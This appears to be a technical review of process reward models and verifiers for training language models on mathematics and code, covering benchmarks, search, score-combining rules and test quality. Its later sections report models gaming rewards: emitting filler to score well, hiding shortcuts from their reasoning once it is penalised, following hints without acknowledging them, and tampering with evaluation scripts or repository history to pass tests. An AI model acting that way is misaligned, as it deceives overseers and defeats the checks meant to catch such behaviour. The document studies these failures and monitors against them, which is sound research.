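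PRMBench tests models on a large set of planted errors. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of error into sound solutions from PRM800K, and added a ninth category of sound alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved the changes in over 92% of those checked. The score combines performance on right and wrong steps. Random guessing gets 50, and people scored 83.8. Of the 25 models tested, the best were o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both at 68.8, just ahead of Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model at 68.2.

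Some models were much too lenient. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the sound steps but caught only 21.2% of the bad ones. The overall score also combines different definitions of a bad step. Zhang and colleagues' larger model scored 78.6 on false statements made with confidence but 50.4 on redundant steps, which PRMBench counts as errors. A redundant step can be valid, so this low score matters only to a developer who wants concise traces.

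A planted error can be easy to detect if the later steps don't change with it. If step 3 gives the discount as £3 but step 4 still subtracts £2, a model can detect the mismatch without identifying which figure is wrong. Chi and Wang (2026) avoid this in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* by starting from logical arguments written in symbols. They corrupt one step, use a prover to check that it no longer follows from the earlier ones, and recompute everything after it. They then translate both versions into ordinary language with the same names and background.

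On 100 of these traces, each with seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of the traces. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. The gap between the two measures could simply reflect accumulated mistakes. If the first error is at step 5 and a model judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time, independently, it will get all five right only 49% of the time. Chi and Wang instead take the gap as evidence that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification.

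### Padding, rewording and swapped questions

Two papers seem to disagree about whether added length affects scores. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reworded solutions and made them longer or shorter. The scores from Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and a Skywork model nearly always changed by less than 0.1. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) inserted redundant steps and found that Zhang and colleagues' model gave inflated scores to 47.6% of the traces.

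Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted as a change. Shihab and colleagues counted any relative rise of more than 10%, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 qualified. They had planted errors in half of their original traces, which probably gave many of those traces low starting scores. Tiwari and colleagues would have recorded the same increase as almost no change.

The rule for combining step scores may also contribute. Shihab and colleagues prove that if a trace's score is the average over its $k$ steps, adding $m$ steps changes it by

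$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ are the average scores of the old and new steps. Suppose a model gives the four steps of trace B 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, an average of 0.66. Four harmless restatements at 0.98 each raise the average to 0.82, although the false step is still there. The lowest score stays at 0.10 and the product falls slightly. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score for the Qwen model, which padding can't easily raise.

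Changes to the meaning exposed different weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. The Qwen model may check that the steps fit together but not that they answer the question. It strongly penalised some solutions with false assumptions inserted but still gave others high scores.

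The altered traces also need checking. Shihab and colleagues also reordered steps where the logic seemed to allow it, and human annotators judged 11.3% of the reordered traces invalid, compared with 3.6% of the padded ones. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applies this kind of test to the user's prompt, with changes such as extra spaces around punctuation.

### Testing in new subjects

Most of these tests use mathematics or logic, and good results there may not carry over to other subjects. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled solutions with expert-annotated errors in medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. They asked five language models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

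Judges that score alike on one of the two questions can score very differently on the other. On graduate-level science problems, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini had almost the same F1 for their verdicts, between 69 and 70. But GPT-4o identified the error in only 41.0% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65.4% for Claude and 61.8% for o3-mini. Another Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, which may have raised Claude's score.

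The rankings also changed with the subject. In medicine, o3-mini was the best at identifying errors, scoring 66.2%, while a single clinician scored 34.4%. But o3-mini did relatively poorly in law, and in Lojban all the models scored well below the human expert. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a developer would still need results from the intended subject.

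Such tests take a lot of expert time to build. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians reached the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues excluded those questions from the results.

The difficulty of the test problems matters as much as their subject. Pandit and colleagues found that many open-source checkers could not match larger proprietary models on the recent olympiad problems in Hard2Verify.

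### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Like Trace B, a judge can be right for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues tested for this with explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but contained faulty reasoning. The best model, o3-mini, identified the flaw in 23.6% of cases and human programmers in 26.4%. When the explanation's verdict was also wrong, both scored about 60%. The low human score suggests that the experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of the models' apparent failures may be reasonable alternative answers.

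*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds the problem much more common when models judge responses than when they solve mathematics questions. On 500 MATH problems, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. When they chose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. Even a random choice would be right half the time. The low rate on MATH conflicts with ProcessBench, where experts found errors in 18.8% of MATH solutions with correct final answers. The two studies used solutions from different models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which assessed the reasoning in the 2026 study, may have missed errors that experts would catch.

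Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, test a judge by comparing its reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation for preferring one response into separate points, usually three to seven, and ask the judge for a fixed number of reasons, such as five. A language model then matches the two lists one to one. The judge's score is the share of the expert's points that its reasons match.

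In one example, a user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the expert. The larger model counted the characters, identified that the other response omitted the product's name, and gave three of the expert's four points. The smaller model gave none of those points and instead cited the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths.

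Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. A score of 100% isn't a realistic target, because a second expert wouldn't match all of the first expert's points either, and a judge could find real faults the first expert missed.

Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the match with the experts fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding correct verdicts in proportion to the quality of their reasons raised the match to 37.2%. It also raised the judge's average accuracy on two other benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%, so checking the reasons can improve the verdicts.

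### What a good test score leaves open

None of these tests shows that a reward model will stay reliable once a policy trains against it. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model to maximise process rewards on competition problems, the rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%.

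## Using the score: selection, search and reinforcement learning

The flaws in a score matter more the harder a developer optimizes for it. Choosing among finished solutions involves the least optimization, steering a search after every step involves more, and training the policy involves the most. The reward models in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment might have done little harm if they had been used only to choose among finished solutions, but training led the policy to produce a lot of text that they overrated.

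The KL divergence gives a rough scale for this pressure, because it measures how far the chosen text has moved from what the policy would write unaided. For best-of-N selection, if no two solutions have the same score, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is 1.2 for 8 solutions, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. Even a very large sample therefore applies little optimization pressure, whereas the pressure from reinforcement learning has no fixed limit.

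### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N can still work with an imperfect reward model because the policy writes every candidate before scoring begins. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions from an older DeepSeek model. A single attempt solved 42.4% of MATH problems, majority voting 57.4%, and the reward model's choices 62.6%.

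The most common problem with picking the top-scored solution appears as the sample grows. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their GSM8K verifier rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suspected that a larger sample was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions gave some protection. With 3,200 solutions per problem, voting among about the top 30 worked best.

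A newer experiment shows the same decline and one way to prevent it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional reward model, which estimates at each step the chance that the solution has just gone irretrievably wrong. The researchers trained this model and the reward models they compared it with on the Math-Shepherd data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and used each to select among solutions to 500 MATH problems.

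| How the solution was chosen | 8 solutions | 32 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Outcome reward model | 51.6% | 51.8% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 54.2% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Conditional model, no error locations | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| Conditional model, 10% of error locations | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| Conditional model, all error locations | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
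| Upper limit (any solution correct) | 73.8% | 84.6% | 90.2% |

When the conditional model was trained only on whether final answers were right, its choices got much worse as the sample grew, even though more problems had a right solution to choose. Training with labels for the first error reversed this trend. Even the full model gained only 3.6 points when the sample grew from 8 to 128 solutions, while the upper limit rose by 16.4 points.

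### Over-optimisation

A score is over-optimised when it keeps rising after the quality it stands for has peaked and begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using answers to general instructions. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They trained smaller "proxy" models on comparisons labelled by that model, then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked how the true score changed.

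With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$ for best-of-N. True quality then peaks at $d=1.67$, or about 43 samples, and is back where it started at about 180,000 samples. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning gave a higher proxy score at the same distance from the starting policy, but no measurable gain in the true score.

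Pan and colleagues explain that the decline is hard to avoid when the policy itself changes. As the policy moves away from its starting point, its traces resemble the reward model's training data less, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

In experiments on reasoning, the score has also risen while quality fell. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary process reward model, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell. The policy had learned to write very long, repetitive solutions. A second process reward model, trained to rank the steps of a solution against one another, led to the same result.

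### Steering a search step by step

In a guided search, the reward model scores unfinished solutions. A typical beam search samples 20 first steps, keeps the four with the highest scores, samples five continuations of each and repeats until the solutions are complete. This avoids wasting computation on solutions that start badly.

Step-by-step search optimizes the score more strongly than the amount of text it generates suggests. Suppose a search samples five versions of every step and keeps the best one, for ten steps. Each choice adds 0.81 to the KL divergence, for a total of 8.1. Choosing among finished solutions would require about 9,000 of them to reach that total, while this search generates only as much text as five full solutions.

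Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared scorers in beam search on the 500 MATH problems, averaging three runs. The columns give the number of samples.

| Scorer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4 | 20 | 100 | Llama3.1-8B, 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 51.9% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 52.1% | 59.9% | 60.1% | 37.9% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
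| Log-ratio reward | 49.5% | 54.2% | 52.6% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| Conditional reward model | 56.1% | 62.9% | 64.1% | 40.2% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

With Llama, all four of these scorers did worse at 100 samples than at 20, while the model trained to rank steps against one another rose from 41.0% to 41.3%. The log-ratio reward, which Yuan and colleagues derived from outcome labels, did worse with more samples for both models.

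The absolute figures warrant some caution, because Cheng and colleagues measured 71.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single attempt at each of the same 500 problems, before any training of their own. The two teams presumably used different prompts. When a search starts from a weak baseline, a better prompt might have produced part of the gain without any search.

Search requires more from a scorer than selection does. Sometimes it compares two continuations of the same text, and sometimes it compares unrelated approaches, one of which may have tackled the hard part first. If a sound approach scores low early on, the search discards it permanently. Scores that are comparable across different problems and approaches should help, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues mixed solutions to different questions and checked whether the correct ones ranked highest. On a measure where 1 is perfect, their model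 scored 0.801 on MATH, compared with 0.781 for the ordinary process reward model. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the lead was only 0.850 to 0.845. To address the same problem, Setlur and colleagues instead added a step's progress to the value of the unfinished solution.

Other work adjusts the search itself. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes one method that sets step boundaries based on the model's confidence, and another that calls the reward model less often and stores results for reuse.

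While developing R1, DeepSeek tried a more ambitious search method, Monte Carlo tree search, and abandoned it. The method, which had worked for board games, explores many branches and learns from the results which are promising. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. First, a text has vastly more possible continuations than a game has moves, and limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the search needs a model that can judge unfinished solutions precisely, and DeepSeek found such a model hard to train and even harder to keep improving.

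### What each way of combining step scores pays for

Reinforcement learning must convert the step scores into a reward for the policy, and the calculation used creates its own incentives. Suppose a reward model gives every step a score of 0.9.

| Rule | Four steps | Twelve steps | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 10.8 | Padding |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.28 | Brevity |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |

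Whether summing step scores favors longer or shorter solutions depends on where the scale's zero is. If the developer subtracts 0.95 from every score, the totals become −0.2 and −0.6, and summing now favors the shorter solution. Summing advantages avoids this problem because a step that doesn't change the expected outcome adds zero to the total.

The minimum is neutral to length only when the scores are free of noise. If step scores vary independently and uniformly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum is 0.84 for four steps and about 0.815 for twelve, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. The minimum also ignores every fault except the worst, so a policy that repairs the second-worst step gets no more reward until it repairs the worst one too.

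### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so a step's credit depends partly on how much text follows it. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest score from that point on and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. The scores below for trace B of the pen problem are invented.

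| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (false) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.65 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Credit under the minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Under the sum, the false third step earns more than the valid subtraction after it, simply because it comes earlier. In practice PURE keeps the standard training code and reweights the scores first:

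$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

At $T=0.1$, the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the third step of trace B gets 99% of the weight, so the reweighted scores add up to almost exactly the minimum.

The team trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: an answer checker, step scores alone, or step scores plus the checker on a tenth of the problems. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

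| Model | Before training | Answer checker | Step scores | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores, but the five results average 48.3%. Step scores alone did about as well as the checker, and runs that used them reached the same accuracy on MATH in only about 30% of the training steps. The combination looks better still, but most of its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 competition questions. Accuracy there was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with either reward alone, which accounts for 4.5 points of the 5-point lead in average accuracy.

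Runs that used the sum collapsed by the 25th update, even with the checker used on a tenth of the problems. By the 80th update, average accuracy was near 30%, well below the untrained model's. In a published example, the policy wrote three planning steps, which scored well, and then six steps of working, some of them wrong. The sum made the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely, which suggests that the runs collapsed because the policy learned to plan without solving the problems.

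The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run trained on step scores alone, the policy's reward eventually rose while its accuracy dropped, in one case at the 270th update. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step cannot depend on whether anything follows, and a harmless remark scores well as an opening. Cheng and colleagues reported each model's best saved version, which presumably predates the collapse and would be hard to identify without an answer key.

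The baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward, created another loophole. Subtracting the average step score at every step took three times as much from a twelve-step solution as from a four-step one, so the policy learned to put its entire solution into one very long step.

In a run that gave step scores double weight, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions, which the answer checker passed because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to give repetitive solutions no reward hardly helped, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed.

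### Tying each step to the outcome

The conditional reward model returns to the product but changes what goes into it. Let $h_t$ be the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that it was still within reach before. The probability that the whole solution of $T$ steps succeeds, and the reward for each step, are

$$S_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t),\qquad r_t=\log(1-h_t).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the step rewards add up to $\log S_T$. Suppose the model assigns $h$ values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90 to the four steps of trace C. The bad subtraction gets a reward of −2.30, the three sound steps together get about −0.07, and the solution's estimated chance of success is about 9%.

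Training raises $S_T$ for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for those with a wrong one. For wrong answers, it also raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. A twelve-step solution with the right answer has the same target as a four-step one, which should counter the product's bias towards short solutions. Padding can't help either, because no step's reward is above zero. But the labels come from Math-Shepherd's continuations, so the false step in trace B would probably still pass.

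Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with several rewards. The table shows their published scores averaged over the three larger benchmarks and over all six.

| Reward | Three larger benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|
| *Without answer checks* | | |
| Ordinary process reward model | 46.8% | 36.9% |
| PURE | 47.8% | 42.2% |
| Conditional reward model | 52.4% | 48.5% |
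| *With answer checks* | | |
| Answer checker only | 50.9% | 43.7% |
| PRIME | 50.5% | 44.5% |
| PURE | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward model | 55.2% | 49.7% |

The conditional model beat the checker without using answer checks during training, although its own training labels had come from answer keys. It led by 1.5 points on the larger benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME it scored 43.3% against 30.0%, a difference of four questions out of 30. Adding the checker to the conditional model lowered the AIME score to 33.3%, which suggests that scores on this small test are noisy.

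The paper derives its reward from the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, under which adding the change in a potential to the reward doesn't change the best policy. The theorem requires a true reward to add to and a potential of zero for finished solutions. Without a checker there is no true reward, and $\log S_T$ is the reward model's own estimate, so the theorem can't rule out reward hacking. A response with no steps would get a perfect score of 1. The policy in the published run didn't exploit this, and its accuracy kept rising, while accuracy fell in the runs that used the two other process reward models. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one run with one policy and doesn't show that a longer run would go as well.

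### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because labels from models were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that such models are useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

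PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), addresses all three points. It uses the log-ratio reward, which scores every token and so needs no definition of a step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes PRIME as deriving these rewards during training from outcome labels alone. In each round, the policy writes new solutions, a checker marks the answers, and the reward model learns from those marks. The reward model therefore continues to train on the kind of text it has to score.

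Cui and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PRIME improved by 15.1% on average over its fine-tuned starting point. Training on the answer checks alone would have produced much of that gain, but PRIME reached the same reward 2.5 times as fast and finished 6.9% higher. A reward model that they left unchanged during training became less accurate as the policy moved away from it.

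Zhang, Shan and colleagues found a smaller benefit. PRIME scored less than a point above the checker over six benchmarks and slightly below it on the three larger ones. On Minerva Math, one of the six, they measured 29.4% for PRIME, while Cheng and colleagues measured 38.6% for a published PRIME model, so the comparison depends a good deal on the set-up.

PRIME still needs a checker. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME applies only to tasks whose outcome is either right or wrong. Its own method trains a similar step reward on comparisons between pairs of attempts, which would also suit tasks with graded results.

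*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a student project, offers less support for step rewards than it first seems to. Its half-billion-parameter model scored higher on GSM8K with process rewards alone than with outcome rewards, and mixtures with 90% and 50% process reward fell in between, at 61.1% and 57.4%. The abstract says process rewards also produced sounder reasoning, but the paper's own results on 45 test questions show the opposite.

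| Training reward | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 79% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 40% | 77% | 3.6 |
| Process only | 22% | 64% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 60% | 84% | 3.5 |

The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. On these questions, training on that reward alone produced fewer matching steps than training on answers. The solutions from process-only training were long and often repeated or contradicted themselves. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed this, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 45 questions and one tiny model.

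None of these replies tests DeepSeek's claim at DeepSeek's scale. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and its traces could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The policies trained with PURE, PRIME and the conditional reward model had at most 7 billion parameters, and Cheng and colleagues capped their solutions at 8,192 tokens. DeepMind's 2022 policy had 70 billion parameters, but it worked on school arithmetic problems, where process supervision made little difference to the final answers. The evidence for selection includes larger models, since OpenAI's process reward model built on GPT-4 and the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model both beat majority voting.

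Published work on large models supports rewarding final answers and, in DeepSeekMath-V2, whole proofs. On small models, step scores can speed up training, as long as something tied to real answers keeps the scores accurate. It is not yet known whether they would also speed up training for a model that already reasons well over long traces, and DeepSeek's objection that they require extra resources still applies.

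### Penalising what a model writes while it thinks

Most of these experiments score the steps of a solution, where removing a step that contains a false subtraction also removes the error. A reasoning model also writes long private deliberations before its solution, and a developer might want to score those too. The effect can be very different, because some of that text only reports what the model is doing. For example, removing a sentence that mentions a shortcut doesn't stop the model from taking it.

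Suppose a policy can do a task honestly and succeed 60% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the checker and always pass. The developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty about the shortcut the worst choice and leaves the silent shortcut as the best.

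At Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also reached a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, vocabulary associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

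If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

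A model can also learn to leave the influence of hints out of its reasoning without being penalized for mentioning it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, put hints such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" into questions and rewarded the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. After reinforcement learning, 88% of the model's responses followed a hint without acknowledging it. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to acknowledge such hints reduced this to 6%. The trained model still exploited the hints, but it acknowledged their influence 94% of the time, so a monitor reading its reasoning could catch it. An earlier fine-tuning meant to make the model ignore hints instead raised the rate of undetected hacks to 99%.

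## Code: tests, partial credit and long tasks

Many mathematics problems have a single answer that a program can compare with a key. A coding task can have many correct solutions, so a developer instead runs the model's program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Suppose a model must write a function that sorts a list `xs`, and it writes `return sorted(set(xs))`, which sorts the items but drops duplicates. If the test lists are [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and the empty list, the function passes every test and earns a reward of 1. Adding [2, 1, 2] to the tests would reduce the reward to 0. The reward therefore reflects only the inputs that the test writer thought of.

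Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but code tests err in both directions. They accept a wrong program when none of the test inputs trigger its bug, and they reject a correct one when they check for something the task description didn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

For larger tasks, developers usually reuse existing tests. In the standard method, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they take a reported problem that was fixed in a public code repository and restore the code to its state before the fix. They then reward the model if its patch passes tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. SWE-bench Verified, the most common benchmark of this kind, has 500 such tasks from Python projects. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that the original programmers wrote these tests to confirm a particular patch,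 not to tell right patches from wrong ones in general.

### How often wrong programs pass

Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

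In one task, the software had to send a database password to another program as text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds of value to text. Few people store a password as a number, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch would have caused trouble in practice.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch beside the human fix to see whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both models saw part of the human fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. The success rate therefore depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Some patches that behaved differently from the human fix may still be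 valid solutions.

Rajan also checked solutions that developers had used for training because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches from the public dataset SWE-smith, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the task described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model judged a larger share to be wrong.

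Competition problems tend to have better tests, because problem setters expect wrong submissions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, to check 216 patches that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution, and the judge rejected four.

| Passing programs | Share found wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading agents' patches, SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% | Yu and colleagues |
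| SWE-smith training data | 6.9% | Rajan |
| R2E-Gym training data | 5.4% | Rajan |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 2.3% | Rajan |
| LeetCode patches | 1.9% | *Precise Debugging Benchmark* |

Part of this range comes from differing definitions. Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed a new test, while Rajan counted a patch only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and a reviewing model also classified it as wrong.

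### Adding tests without adding errors

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the share of wrong programs that pass their tests. On 257 problems, adding tests cut the average from 8.3% to 2.1%. If 30% of a policy's attempts are correct, that would reduce the share of rewarded programs that are wrong from about 16% to 5%.

New tests can also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the human fix. A judging model then assessed whether each test would block its patch, and 30 of the 61 positive verdicts Rajan could check were wrong. Running each new test on both the human fix and the bad patch shows whether it separates them, so no judging model is needed. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, if several different tests reject the same group of solutions,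 that suggests a real fault in the solutions, while a single test that rejects many known-good solutions is probably too slow, ambiguous or outside the specification.

Existing tests can be too strict as well. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be defective, so a low success rate doesn't always mean a task is hard. The team built a judge that explores each task's code and checks whether the instructions are clear and match the tests. Training on the tasks it approved improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

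Occasional bad tests may do little harm. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment with short Python exercises in which leaky tests changed results on new problems by only 0.2 points. A policy that searches for weaknesses in the tests is more dangerous.

### Gaming the tests

The Qwen team reviewed how one of its models behaved on training tasks. In 30% of attempts the model fitted its work to the visible tests, in 21% it searched the repository's history, and in 8% it tampered with the evaluation scripts. The team had already removed later versions of the code from the history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Perhaps as a result, these attempts passed less often than average. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall.

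Closing loopholes in advance was therefore not enough. In further training, the team added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network use and file edits for suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found one. Between rounds, another model reviewed recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added these to the monitor. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row adds the first two.

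| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had a total pass rate almost 8 points higher, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred it. However, the counts also came from the monitor, so any trick it missed is included in the first row as an honest solution.

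Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to mention its shortcuts less often while still taking them. The Qwen monitor checks actions instead, so a model can avoid the penalty only by stopping the flagged behaviour or finding a version that the monitor doesn't detect. Gaming may also have wider effects, since Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments led to broader misalignment.

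### Partial credit

Every attempt at a hard task may fail, in which case the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. A common remedy is to reward the fraction of tests passed. The function that drops duplicates would then score 0.9 if one test list in ten contained a duplicate, which seems fair for a program that is nearly right.

A program that does nothing can earn partial credit too. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and four of the ten test lists are already sorted. A function that returns its input unchanged passes those four tests and earns 0.4. If the other three attempts in its group try to sort the list but crash, they earn 0. GRPO then gives the do-nothing function an advantage of +1.73. A perfect program in its place would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. Requiring every test to pass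 avoids this problem, but all four attempts would then earn 0 and the group would provide no signal.

Compilers and runtime errors offer another kind of partial credit. StepCoder gives +1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for code that doesn't compile. A do-nothing function that fails tests without crashing would still score higher than a serious attempt that crashes. *Afterburner* (2025), which trains a model to improve existing programs, rewards changes instead, giving 1 for turning a failing program into a passing one and −1 for the reverse.

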